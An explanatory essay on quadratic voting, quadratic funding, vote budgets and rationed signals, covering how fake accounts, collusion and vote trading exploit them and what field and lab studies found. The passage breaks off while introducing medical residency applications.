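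Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated how much cheating a large electorate could withstand, using figures based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. The person with the strongest feelings could do serious damage by secretly voting as one or two dozen people, if nobody expected it. If others did expect it, they would buy more votes because they would see a greater chance of a close result, and the cheat would need hundreds of thousands of identities. Three to seven of the most extreme voters could do similar damage by secretly colluding, but about a thousand would have to collude if others expected it. These results rest on rough approximations rather than full proofs, though Weyl was at least 90% confident in them.

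Weyl argued that the authorities would probably notice purchases large enough to do real harm. That may be true of a state election, where officials know who the voters are, but on a website that checks only phone numbers, two dozen accounts could cost $2.40.

People with only one account each can also gain by trading votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes this problem in a programme run by Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards useful projects after the fact. Its voters can't split their votes among several accounts. But suppose two voters have 100 credits each and care about different projects. If each spends all their credits on their own project, each project gets 10 votes. If each spends 50 credits on each project, each project gets 2 × √50, or 14.1 votes. Each project then has 41% more votes for the same number of credits, and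 it looks as if two people like it.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, applied the same idea to donations. In quadratic funding, people give money to projects, and a sponsor tops up each project's total to

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … )²,

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the individual donations. If 100 people each give $1, the project receives 100², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the sponsor adds nothing.

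The subsidy is meant to counteract free-riding. The more people share the benefit of a project, such as free software, the less each is inclined to give, so the sponsor adds more to projects with many small donors. Under assumptions similar to those for quadratic voting, each project receives the amount that is best for the group as a whole.

But the subsidy depends on the number of accounts, not the number of people. If accounts cost 10 cents each, someone could spend $110 to buy 100 accounts and give his own project $1 from each, and collect $10,000. Buterin and colleagues assume that the sponsor can verify who people are, and warn that the scheme would otherwise be a "money pump" for fraudsters.

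A sponsor with a limited budget can pay only part of the subsidy. Buterin and colleagues suggest a weighted average that gives the quadratic formula a weight of *α* and the sum of the donations a weight of 1 − *α*. In their example, *α* is 0.1 and a fraudster gives $1 from each of 20 accounts. They calculate that he gets back 0.1 × 20², or $40, and that he would need more than ten accounts to make a profit. This omits the other part of the average, which returns another 0.9 × $20, or $18. He therefore gets $58 for his $20, and even two accounts make a profit, turning $2 into $2.20. A small *α* limits the profit per account but doesn't remove it.

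Real people find it harder to cheat together than one person with 100 accounts does, because each member may gain by secretly not paying. In another of their examples, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, receive $1 million and share it equally. A member who secretly keeps his $1,000 reduces the total to $980,100 and his own share from $10,000 to $9,801, leaving him $801 better off. Such a group may not last unless its members can check who paid.

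### Gitcoin's repeated rounds

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, uses quadratic funding in regular rounds and had completed eight by December 2020. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows why repetition helps people collude. Suppose two developers each have $100 and give $50 to their own project and $50 to the other's. Each project then receives (√50 + √50)², or $200, so both developers double their money.

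If the second developer doesn't return the favour, the first gets back only $50 and loses $50. In a single round, that risk might prevent the deal. In repeated rounds, the first developer can refuse to cooperate next time, so keeping the bargain may be worthwhile for both. Such a deal requires no fake accounts, but this argument is theoretical and doesn't show how many Gitcoin users made one.

To limit fake accounts, Gitcoin introduced an identity check called Gitcoin Passport. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users must link one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens. A management team also decides which projects to list. Like a free vote, the quadratic formula thus depends on convincing fake accounts being difficult or expensive to create, and the reward for creating one is larger because the sponsor adds money.

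Sponsors can also give less to donors who often support the same projects. With two donors who give *a* and *b*, the formula expands to

(√*a* + √*b*)² = *a* + *b* + 2√(*ab*).

The sponsor pays the last term. With more donors there is one such term for every pair, so the sponsor can reduce the subsidy for suspicious pairs without touching the rest. One version multiplies a pair's subsidy by

*M*/(*M* + *S*),

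where *S* is the sum of √(*ab*) over every project that both have supported, and *M* is an amount that the sponsor chooses. If *M* is $10, two people who each give $1 to one common project keep 91% of their subsidy. Two accounts that each give $1 to the same 90 projects keep only 10%. No pair can ever collect more than $20 from the sponsor, however much they give.

This discount works better against the two developers who keep backing each other than against a crowd of new accounts. If 100 fake accounts each give $1 to one project, every pair overlaps only once, and the subsidy falls only from $9,900 to $9,000. Reducing *M* to 10 cents would cut it to $900, but a project backed by 100 honest strangers giving $1 each would lose just as much. The discount also penalises friends who honestly like the same things.

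### Votes that depend on a balance

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are groups that vote on a blockchain, often about shared funds worth millions of dollars. Members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. Most DAOs count one vote per token, which gives the largest holders most of the power. Some designers have therefore proposed counting the square root of each balance, so that a wallet (a blockchain account) with 10,000 tokens would get 100 votes.

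In Lalley and Weyl's original quadratic voting scheme, voters spend credits, so they save them for the questions they care about. In the DAO version, which goes by the same name, voters only have to hold tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens can cast 100 votes on every proposal, including ones they hardly care about, and keep all their tokens. The number of votes therefore reflects the square root of a voter's holdings, not how strongly they feel about the proposal.

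Anyone can also open as many wallets as they like. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) proved that the fees blockchains charge for moving tokens into a wallet and for casting a vote don't discourage people from splitting their tokens, although supporters of square-root voting had hoped they would.

Suppose the total fee is 1 token per wallet. A wallet that holds *w* tokens uses up *w* + 1 tokens and casts √*w* votes. A wallet with 4 tokens casts 2 votes for 5 tokens, or 0.4 votes per token. One with 1 token casts 1 vote for 2 tokens, or 0.5 votes per token. One with a quarter of a token casts half a vote for 1.25 tokens, or 0.4 votes per token. The balance that yields the most votes per token is 1 token, the same as the fee. Someone with 10,000 tokens can therefore fill 5,000 wallets and cast 5,000 votes, instead of about 100 from a single wallet.

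For a budget of *A* tokens and a fee of *c* per wallet, the most votes an attacker can get is about

*A*/(2√*c*).

Someone with a million tokens gets 500,000 votes, 100 times as many as someone with 10,000 tokens. The square root was supposed to reduce that advantage to 10 times.

A higher fee per wallet reduces everybody's votes but not the advantage of wealth. The person with 10,000 tokens gets 2,500 votes if the fee rises to 4 tokens, and 500 if it rises to 100. He would gain nothing from a second wallet only if the fee were at least a third of his balance, or about 3,333 tokens. Anyone with less than that could not vote at all, and someone with a million tokens would still gain by splitting them between wallets.

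Bennett and colleagues proved a similar result for any rule that bases votes only on a wallet's balance. If some balance earns even a fraction of a vote, an attacker can split his tokens into many wallets of that size, so twice as many tokens get him about twice as many votes. A fixed fee per wallet makes each wallet more expensive but doesn't change this pattern. A fee that rose with each wallet a person opened could stop him, but the DAO would have to know which wallets belonged to the same person.

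### The cost of capturing real DAO votes

For each of five DAOs, Bennett and colleagues then recalculated the ten most recent votes completed as of April 2026 under different rules. Uniswap runs a cryptocurrency exchange, Compound a lending service and ENS a system of names for wallets. Arbitrum and ZKsync process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply. The table shows the average amount an attacker would need to match all the votes cast, if he split his tokens between wallets in the best way and everyone else used their actual wallets.

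| DAO | One vote per token | Square root of balance | Fourth root of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

On Uniswap, the square root makes the attack about 4,000 times cheaper. An honest holder who kept the same $74,900 in one wallet would have only 1/259 of the votes needed. The fourth root makes an attack cheaper still, because it takes even more votes away from large holders who don't split their tokens.

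The table shows how much money an attacker needs to have, not how much he loses. Under one vote per token, he could borrow the $302.6 million worth of tokens, or buy them and sell them after the vote, and lose only the interest, the fees and any fall in price. In the best attack on the square-root rule, half the money goes on fees, so he would lose about $37,000 of the $74,900. The attacker's losses under the two rules could therefore differ by much less than a factor of 4,000.

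The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts. Holders typically vote with only about 5% of a DAO's tokens, so a visible attack might bring out many more voters. Honest holders could also split their own tokens. If they all did, power would again be proportional to wealth, and everyone would have wasted money on fees.

Checking identities would help, but only if a convincing false identity costs more than the attacker can gain from it. Bennett and colleagues also suggest requiring a proposal to pass two votes, one counted by the square root of each holder's tokens and one by the tokens themselves. An attacker on Uniswap would then need the $302.6 million again. But large holders would regain much of their power, because they could block any proposal in the token vote and split their tokens between accounts to win the square-root vote. A third option is to also require support from a minimum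 number of verified people.

### Colorado's budget bills

A legislature can easily tell its voters apart. In spring 2019, Colorado's lawmakers had $40 million to spend on more than 100 bills that would together cost over $120 million. Democrats in the state's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to set priorities (Colorado Sun, 2019). The year before, each had received 15 votes for 15 favourite bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals.

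Quadratic voting produced a clearer ranking. A bill on equal pay for women came first, and five of the top ten bills concerned health care. Hansen said members had cast some extra votes for their own bills but had not spent everything on them. He also said the party would undoubtedly have funded many of the same bills anyway. Hansen was not a neutral judge, because he had introduced the system, and there was no comparison group. Democrats in the state Senate just ranked their favourite bills, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought this was less complicated and led to a similar outcome.

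Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and tax refunds, got fewer votes. According to Hansen, members knew these proposals would get funding anyway and didn't want to waste votes on them. The formula *v* = *pU*/2 predicts this, because a vote that can't change the result isn't worth buying, however much the result matters. A low total can therefore mean either that people don't care or that they think the matter is settled. Party leaders had to correct for this by funding some low-ranked bills they considered too important to ignore.

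The system ended because of its secrecy. RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped launch, collected the votes, reported only the totals and destroyed the individual score sheets. In Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), Judge David Goldberg ruled that this violated Colorado's open meetings law, although he called quadratic voting itself lawful and useful. Goodland reported in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that House Democrats used a new process that spring.

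Hansen had valued the secrecy because it protected members from political pressure. Secrecy also makes vote trading harder, since nobody can check whether a partner kept a promise. But the public has a right to know how its representatives vote, so a legislature can't easily use this defence.

### Surveys and the LessWrong review

Surveys usually ask people how strongly they favour or oppose a policy on a Likert scale. Nothing limits how many strong answers a person can give, so many people choose the end of the scale on every issue. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) was an early comparison of Likert scales with quadratic voting, and several researchers have since tested whether quadratic votes separate people who really care about an issue from those who don't.

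In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans about ten policies. They randomly assigned people to answer on a Likert scale, on a Likert scale with an extra question about how important each issue was to them, or by quadratic voting with 100 credits, enough for 10 votes on one issue or 3 on each of the ten. Respondents could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage.

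The Likert scale predicted these actions reasonably well. The extra question improved the predictions somewhat, and quadratic voting improved them most consistently. Quadratic voting revealed differences among people who would have chosen the same answer on a Likert scale, and showed a clearer link between support for a policy and whether a person stood to benefit from it. But it requires more thought from respondents, and Cavaillé and colleagues warn that people may cut votes at random if the budget is too tight.

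In experiments described by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), participants rated charities in one experiment and aspects of watching videos in another, then said how much of a possible $35 prize they would donate to each. Quadratic votes matched the donations better than Likert ratings did, and medium and large voting budgets worked better than small ones.

These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement comes from the rising price, because quadratic voting also gives people a limited budget, which a Likert scale lacks. The respondents also had little reason to cheat, since their answers didn't decide anything.

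LessWrong, a discussion forum, has used quadratic prices to choose the best posts of past years. Only people who registered before a certain date can vote, according to *Vote in the LessWrong review!* (2022 Review voting phase), so opening new accounts after voting begins is useless. In the review of posts from 2020, *n* votes on a post cost (*n*² + *n*)/2 points, according to *2020 review final voting*. The first vote cost 1 point, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so the total rose about half as fast as *v*². Each voter had 500 points, enough to give 4 votes to each of 50 posts.

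If voters overspend, the software scales down all their votes, so they don't have to correct their choices themselves. If someone spends 550 points, the software divides the cost of each vote by 1.1. Nine votes on a post, which cost 45 points, then count as about 8.6 votes, the number that 40.9 points would buy.

Quadratic voting takes a lot of work. In *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, one organiser estimated he could vote on 75 posts in about 20 minutes, while a colleague needed about two hours and feared most people would find the system too complicated. For the 2020 review, LessWrong used seven buttons for the preliminary votes. In *Do you want quadratic voting in the final voting phase*, an organiser was inclined to keep the buttons for the final vote too, because a separate system for fine-tuning votes didn't seem worth the extra complexity.

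## What does a limited budget of votes reveal?

Colorado's lawmakers spent credits instead of money on their votes, but they still had to choose between bills, because a credit spent on one was not available for another. The opportunity cost of doing something is the best alternative a person gives up for it. A vote budget gives every vote an opportunity cost without charging anybody money. The number of credits needed doesn't have to rise with each additional vote, as it does in quadratic voting.

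The opportunity cost of using a vote is real for someone with many other favourites but small for someone who cares about only one item.

### Three voters and two motions

Suppose A, B and C have to decide on two motions. The table shows how much each person gains or loses if a motion passes.

| | Motion 1 | Motion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +5 |
| B | −1 | +5 |
| C | +5 | −1 |

If everyone has one vote per motion, motion 1 fails by 2–1 and motion 2 passes by 2–1. A and B gain 5 each and C loses 1, for a total of 9. C's strong support for motion 1 counts for no more than A's mild opposition.

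Now suppose each person has two votes to divide between the motions. If they all cast both votes on the motion they care about most, motion 1 passes by 2–0 and motion 2 by 4–0. Motion 1 adds 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 to the total, which rises to 12.

But B's two votes are enough to pass motion 2, so A can use both of its own votes against motion 1 and force a 2–2 tie. If a coin toss settles ties, this raises A's expected gain from 4 to 4.5 and lowers the expected total from 12 to 10.5.

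B can then move one vote to motion 1 and defeat it by 3–2, while B's other vote still passes motion 2. C has now lost motion 1 anyway, so C would respond by using both votes to defeat motion 2. A and B would then want to move votes back. If people only vote the way they really feel, no fixed division of the votes is stable here, because at least one person can always gain by changing. A's votes against motion 1 are also a poor guide to how strongly A feels, because A cares five times as much about motion 2 but expects B's votes to pass it.

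### When voters don't know each other's preferences

A's plan depends on knowing what B and C want. *Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) studies voters who lack this knowledge. Each voter divides a fixed number of votes between two issues, and everyone votes at the same time. Each issue is equally likely to matter to a voter a lot or a little, and the voter is equally likely to be for or against it. Voters' preferences are independent of one another.

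With two voters and two issues, each voter does best by putting every vote on the issue they care about more. If they disagree on both issues but have different priorities, each wins the one that matters more to them, whereas majority rule would leave both to a coin toss. Hortala-Vallve proved that, among rules that treat all voters alike and all issues alike and give people no reason to misstate their preferences, none does better on average.

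With three voters, the result depends on how much more the important issue matters. Letting one keen supporter overrule two mild opponents raises the voters' total benefit if the important issue is worth more than twice as much as the other. But Hortala-Vallve could show that a vote budget is the best rule only if the important issue is worth at least three times as much. Between two and three times, no rule can always side with the keen minority without giving people a reason to exaggerate. Below two times, majority rule is best. In a second equilibrium, everyone splits their votes evenly, which produces the same results as majority rule.

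In the example with A, B and C, the important motion is worth five times as much as the other, so the budget should work well if preferences are private. It fails because the voters know each other's preferences. Hortala-Vallve warns that voters act more strategically when they know more about their opponents, and that there may then be no stable division of votes.

The rule for ties also matters. Hortala-Vallve gives a tied issue to the side with more people, because if a coin toss broke ties among three voters, the budget would do worse than majority rule. In the example, giving ties to the larger side would let A defeat motion 1 outright with two votes. B would still pass motion 2, and C could not change either result. That outcome is stable, but the total is 9, the same as without a budget.

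### Saving votes for later

Committees usually make decisions one at a time. Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposed giving each member one vote per meeting, which they could use then or save for later. Her example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which regularly decides whether to change interest rates.

In the model, members know how strongly they feel about today's decision but not about future ones. The strength of their feelings varies independently between members and between meetings, and everyone knows its distribution. Members are as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it. The number of meetings is fixed.

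With two members and two meetings, each member should vote at the first meeting if they feel more strongly than average about the decision, and otherwise save the vote for the second. Under ordinary voting, members get their way 75% of the time, because they agree half the time and win half the coin tosses when they disagree. If members can save votes and their strengths of feeling are evenly distributed, they get their way at the first meeting 87.5% of the time when they feel strongly and 62.5% of the time when they don't. At the second meeting, they still get their way 75% of the time on average.

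With three members, saving votes can do harm. Suppose two members vote at the first meeting and the third saves. At the last meeting, the third has two votes and the others have one each. Leftover votes are worthless, so everyone spends all they have, however little they care. The third member can force a coin toss against the other two without feeling more strongly than they do. In Casella's two-meeting example, storable votes do worse than ordinary ones with three or five members and better with any other number. They also do better when there are more meetings and when extreme feelings are rare.

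### Laboratory tests

In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested the idea on 182 students in groups of two, three or six. Each group voted on two or three proposals in a row. Everyone had one regular vote per proposal, plus two or three bonus votes to use whenever they liked. A computer assigned each person a random value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and students earned money when a vote went their way.

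In the table, 0 means settling every disagreement by coin toss and 100 means always choosing the side with more at stake.

| Group size | Ordinary votes, predicted | Storable votes, predicted | Average gain in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 to 53 | +38 |
| 3 | 86 | 80 to 86 | −3 |
| 6 | 81 | 86 to 87 | +4 |

The students achieved 93% of the improvement that storable votes made possible, although few of them followed the theoretical strategy. In groups of two with two proposals, for instance, they should have used either both bonus votes on the first proposal or neither, but many used one when they cared moderately about it. They did well because nearly all of them cast more votes when more was at stake. Voters apparently don't have to solve a hard problem in game theory for a budget to work.

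In *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009) studied pairs of people with opposing interests who divided their votes among several issues at once. Participants voted less honestly and more strategically as they gained experience. They earned nearly as much as theory predicted, even when their choices were far from what it predicted.

### A quota for every answer

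A stricter kind of budget limits how often people can give each answer. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) describes two people who each value a proposal at −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. Ideally, the side with more at stake would win, but if the two simply state their values, anyone with a 1 will claim a 2. *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2012) reports a laboratory voting game of this kind in which participants paired with random partners overwhelmingly exaggerated.

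Now suppose the two people face 100 such decisions and must claim each value exactly 25 times. Claiming a 2 on a minor decision then means claiming less on one that matters more. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that people do best by being as truthful as the quota allows, and that as the number of decisions grows, everyone's average result approaches what complete honesty would achieve.

The quota itself forces some lies, because real preferences rarely match it exactly. With four decisions, a person has to misstate about 1.3 of them on average. With 100 decisions it is about 7, and with 10,000 about 70, or 0.7%. In general, the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein*, corrected the paper's limit on the number of lies, but the main result stands.)

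The proof assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions, that the value of several decisions is the sum of their separate values, and that the designer knows how common each preference is. The last assumption is hard for a rating site to meet. If the site required every reviewer to use each of five marks equally often, people could no longer give everyone five stars, but someone who carefully chooses good restaurants would have to give some of them one star.

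Jackson and Sonnenschein also proved that groups can gain almost nothing by colluding when there are many decisions. Their scheme compares people's answers and replaces a group's answers if they are correlated in ways that would rarely happen by chance. The result applies to a known set of people who each care about all the decisions, so it doesn't cover somebody who opens a hundred accounts to promote one restaurant.

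### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2022) tried vote budgets on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four measures proposed for that November's ballot. The measures concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the measures according to importance.

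One group then received a single bonus vote to add to any measure. One is enough because, in a large electorate, people with several bonus votes would do best to put them all on one issue. The other group used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, with each vote on a different measure. To make the choices matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any measure that passed.

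Most people (74%) with a bonus vote put it on the measure they had given the most points. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24%. Neither system changed any result. The closest vote was on immigration, which failed by 129–125 under majority rule and by 181–170 with bonus votes. In the quadratic group, it failed by 136–130 under majority rule and by 124.6–124.4 under quadratic voting.

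Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates at random from each group, because one election is weak evidence of how often a budget would change the outcome. In the table, 0% of the possible benefit means that decisions are random, and 100% means that the side with more points always wins. The figures are averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes.

| | Bonus vote | Simplified quadratic voting |
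|---|---|---|
| Electorates in which a minority won at least one measure | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible benefit under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Share of the possible benefit under the new system | 85% | 98% |
| Minority wins that lowered the overall benefit | 11% | 31% |

These improvements are not statistically significant. In simulations using the participants' actual choices, the bonus vote did harm in 28% of the electorates where a minority won, and quadratic voting did harm in 36%. On immigration, opponents cast most of the bonus votes even though supporters had assigned more points. This result involved few people and may have been due to chance.

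The two columns can't be compared directly because majority rule already did so well in the quadratic group. When Casella and Sanchez combined the groups and simulated both systems, quadratic voting captured 97% of the possible benefit, the bonus vote 94% and majority rule 89%. Most of the gain came from making people choose, and the quadratic weights added a little more. Nobody in the study campaigned, traded votes or used a second account.

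### How large should the budget be?

On a rating site, a budget can make people choose between items they would otherwise all upvote. Suppose 1,000 people use a site with 100 items, of which 20 are excellent, 40 decent and 40 bad. Each person sees 4 excellent items, 8 decent ones and 8 bad ones. With free votes, they upvote all 12 excellent and decent items. With a budget, they upvote the excellent ones first and use any remaining votes on decent ones. The last column shows the factor by which one vote multiplies the odds that an item is excellent rather than decent.

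| Votes per person | Votes for each excellent item | Votes for each decent item | Factor per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 8 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 6 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | Certain proof |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | Certain proof |

A budget of 12 or more votes doesn't constrain anyone, so it reveals nothing that free votes wouldn't. The best budget is 4, the number of excellent items each person sees. Cutting it to 1 eliminates three quarters of the votes without making the remaining ones more informative. A withheld vote also no longer proves that an item isn't excellent, because people withhold their vote from three of the four excellent items they see.

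Small budgets are worse on sites with more items. If the same 1,000 people had 10,000 items to judge, a budget of 4 votes each would leave at least 6,000 items without any votes. Medium and large budgets also did better than small ones in the experiments with charities and online videos.

Real voters make mistakes, and a site doesn't know in advance how many excellent items each person will see. Someone who reads 1,000 posts a month has to be very selective with 20 votes, while someone who reads 10 can vote for all of them. A site could make the budget proportional to the number of items a person has viewed, but then someone could get more votes by using software to view items.

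The quality of items also varies over time. If votes expire each month, people will use them on decent items when there is nothing excellent. Letting people save votes, as Casella proposed, would keep their standard steadier, but it would also let an attacker collect votes for months and use them all in one day.

### What a budget costs an attacker

Honest voters spread their votes over everything they like, while a paid promoter concentrates his on one item. In Spence's model, a signal works because it is harder to send for the people it should exclude. Concentrating votes is instead easiest for a promoter with one client, who gives up nothing by doing so because he has no other use for his votes.

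He also gets a new budget with every account. The next table shows how many accounts he needs to match an excellent item in the example above, assuming that honest users never give an item more than one vote.

| Votes per person | At most one vote per item | Any number of votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 200 | 17 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

If people can give each item only one vote, a promoter who buys accounts at 10 cents each pays $20 with a budget of 4, the same as without a budget. A budget of 1 cuts this to $5 because it removes so many honest votes. Letting people put all their votes on one item, as storable votes do, also makes the attack cheaper. A quadratic price is a compromise, since an account with 4 credits could cast two votes for an item and the promoter would need 100 accounts.

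A budget is more useful against people who promote many items. Without one, the promoter could use the same 200 accounts to vote for 20 different clients. With 4 votes per account and one vote per item, he would need 1,000 accounts, raising his bill from $20 to $100. A budget also limits vote trading, which a small charge did not stop. A developer with four stars to give can trade at most four, and only by withholding them from projects she admires.

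Attackers can also try to use up other people's votes. Hortala-Vallve points out that adding a proposal to the agenda can change how people vote on the existing ones, which gives everyone a reason to manipulate the agenda. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella 2011) examines agenda control in committees whose members have one bonus vote each. On most websites, anyone can add to the agenda by posting something. If upvotes and downvotes come out of the same budget of 4, someone can post four outrageous items for readers to downvote, which may leave many of them with no votes to support the item he wants to keep down.

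## What happened where signals and top marks were rationed?

Limiting votes is useful only if the people who read them take a scarce vote more seriously than a plentiful one. A dating site, several job markets and a few American colleges have tried rationing signs of interest or praise. The dating site's results are the easiest to interpret because it was the only one to hand out these signs at random.

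### Two roses or eight

In *Propose with a rose*, Lee and Niederle (2014) describe an experiment they ran with a South Korean dating company during two special events in the summer of 2008. The 613 participants had never married, and nearly all had been to college. Each paid about $50.

For five days, participants could browse profiles and ask up to ten people for a date by sending a ready-made note. They could also attach a "virtual rose" to a note to show special interest. The roses were free, but the company gave most people only two, and gave eight to a randomly chosen 20%. Over the next four days, everyone saw the notes and roses they had received and decided which to accept. Nobody could see what anyone else had sent or received.

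Participants sent 1,921 notes, and recipients accepted 295. Men accepted 23.6% of notes with a rose and 19.7% of those without, while women accepted 12.9% and 12.3%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But when Lee and Niederle compared notes sent to the same person and adjusted for the sender's age, location and desirability, a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth.

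Lee and Niederle measured desirability with a score that the company calculated from income, height, education, a photograph and other details, and did not show to members. They divided each sex into a bottom 30%, a middle 40% and a top 30%. Being in the middle group instead of the bottom one raised a sender's chance of acceptance by 4.8 percentage points, and a rose had about two thirds of that effect.

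People with eight roses also got more dates from the notes they sent.

| | Two roses | Eight roses |
|---|---|---|
| Women who had at least one note accepted | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Accepted notes per woman | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Men who had at least one note accepted | 31.3% | 45.2% |
| Accepted notes per man | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The figures for men cover only those who lived in or near Seoul and had fully verified profiles, because the draw happened to give eight roses to too many of the company's long-standing members.

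The company didn't tell participants that some people had more roses than others. A woman with two roses probably assumed that a man who sent her one had used half his supply, when he might have had seven left. If everyone had known about the larger allowance, or received it, each rose might have been less persuasive. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a scarce signal, but not how much weaker their response would be if the signal were less scarce.

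### Who responded to a rose

A rose should matter most to someone who would otherwise doubt that the sender is serious. Very desirable people have little reason for such doubts, and roses had no effect on acceptance in the top group. In the middle group, a rose raised acceptance by 7.8 percentage points, compared with an overall acceptance rate of about 18%. The estimate for the bottom group was 5.4 percentage points, but it was imprecise because few people wrote to them.

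Roses also worked well when the sender was more desirable than the recipient. A rose from someone in the top group raised acceptance by 12 points in the middle group and 16 points in the bottom group. But roses from the bottom group to the middle group raised acceptance by 11 points, which doesn't fit this explanation because those recipients had no obvious reason to think the sender was out of reach.

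Senders might have attached roses to the notes that were most likely to succeed anyway. To check for this, Lee and Niederle used only the differences in rose use that came from the random allowance. The estimated effect was then 4.1 points, similar to the earlier estimate but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the middle group, it was 6.4 points and still statistically significant.

Roses might also have worked simply by drawing the recipient's attention. If so, they should have helped most with the top group, who had the most notes to read. Lee and Niederle looked at people who had received two to ten notes, among whom the top and middle groups had similar numbers of notes and roses. A rose raised acceptance by 7.5 points in the middle group but lowered it by 4.9 points in the top group, though the drop could be chance.

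It is less clear whether roses led to more dates overall or just diverted dates from other senders. Among people in the middle group with up to three notes, those who received a rose accepted 0.26 more notes on average than those who didn't. But this comparison covers only 97 people, and nearly all of the difference came from men.

Many participants wasted their roses. Among those who sent notes, 69% of women and 32% of men sent some without a rose while they still had roses left. More than 30% of notes to the top group carried a rose, although roses had no effect there.

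### Why a limited free signal is believable

An applicant can tell every employer "you are my first choice", so employers have little reason to believe it. A preference signal is also free, but an applicant can send it to only one employer. Coles, Kushnir and Niederle (2010) show in *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets* what this limit can achieve when employers can't pursue everyone they like.

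The simplest example has two firms and two workers. Everyone has a favourite on the other side, chosen at random, and each firm can make one offer. Without signals, each firm makes an offer to its favourite worker. Half the time both firms choose the same worker, which leaves one firm and one worker unmatched. The average number of matches is 1.5.

Now each worker can send one signal, which goes to their favourite firm. Half the time, each firm receives one signal, and both workers get jobs if each firm makes an offer to the worker who signalled to it. The other half of the time, one firm receives both signals. Each firm then makes an offer to its own favourite worker, which produces 1.5 matches on average, as before. The overall average rises to 1.75.

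Workers gain from signals because they are more likely to get a job and to get the one they want, but firms may not gain. If hiring its favourite is worth 1 to a firm and hiring the other worker is worth *x*, a firm gets 0.75 on average without signals and (5 + 2*x*)/8 when both firms respond to them. That is 0.825 if *x* is 0.8, but 0.725 if *x* is 0.4. Firms can lose because one that makes a safe offer to a worker who signalled may be taking the other firm's favourite.

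Coles and colleagues proved that in larger markets too, more matches form and workers do better when firms respond to signals, while firms may gain or lose. Signals help most when there are similar numbers of firms and workers. Coles and colleagues also found that the more other firms favour workers who signalled to them, the more reason each firm has to do the same, because an offer to a worker who signalled elsewhere is then more likely to fail.

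Signals can also do harm. Kushnir, in *Harmful Signaling in Matching Markets*, studies a market in which nearly all workers have the same, well-known preferences and a few have unusual ones. Only the firms that receive signals learn which workers are unusual, and this difference in information can lead to poorly coordinated offers.

### Economists' two signals

Informal promises can work in a small profession. In the early 1990s, American clinical psychology programmes filled their internships by telephone in a single day. According to Coles and colleagues, one programme with five places made its first offers to its 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 12th choices, because the last three had said they would accept at once. Applicants apparently kept such promises, perhaps because, as one director put it, "you see these people again."

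An economics department may receive hundreds of job applications but typically interviews only about twenty people, over one weekend at an annual conference. In 2006, the American Economic Association began letting each job seeker send signals to two employers.

The association advised applicants to signal to departments that would interview them only if they signalled, rather than simply to their two favourites. One example was a department that might think a candidate too good to accept its offer. The dating experiment supports this advice, since roses had no effect on people who already expected interest.

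Not everyone followed it. Lee and Niederle cite a 2008 survey of candidates in which only 66% said they had used the signals. Candidates from universities ranked between 151st and 480th sent 4% of their signals to the top ten departments and another 21% to those ranked 11th to 50th, which were very likely to ignore them. In the survey, signals were associated with more interviews. But the candidates had volunteered to take part, and the researchers did not know everywhere the candidates had applied or exactly how strong they were.

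### Why hospitals wanted signals

After medical school, new doctors in the United States train for several years in a hospital programme called a residency. They apply through a central online system run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), and programmes invite some of them to interviews. Both sides then rank each other, and a clearinghouse assigns the places.

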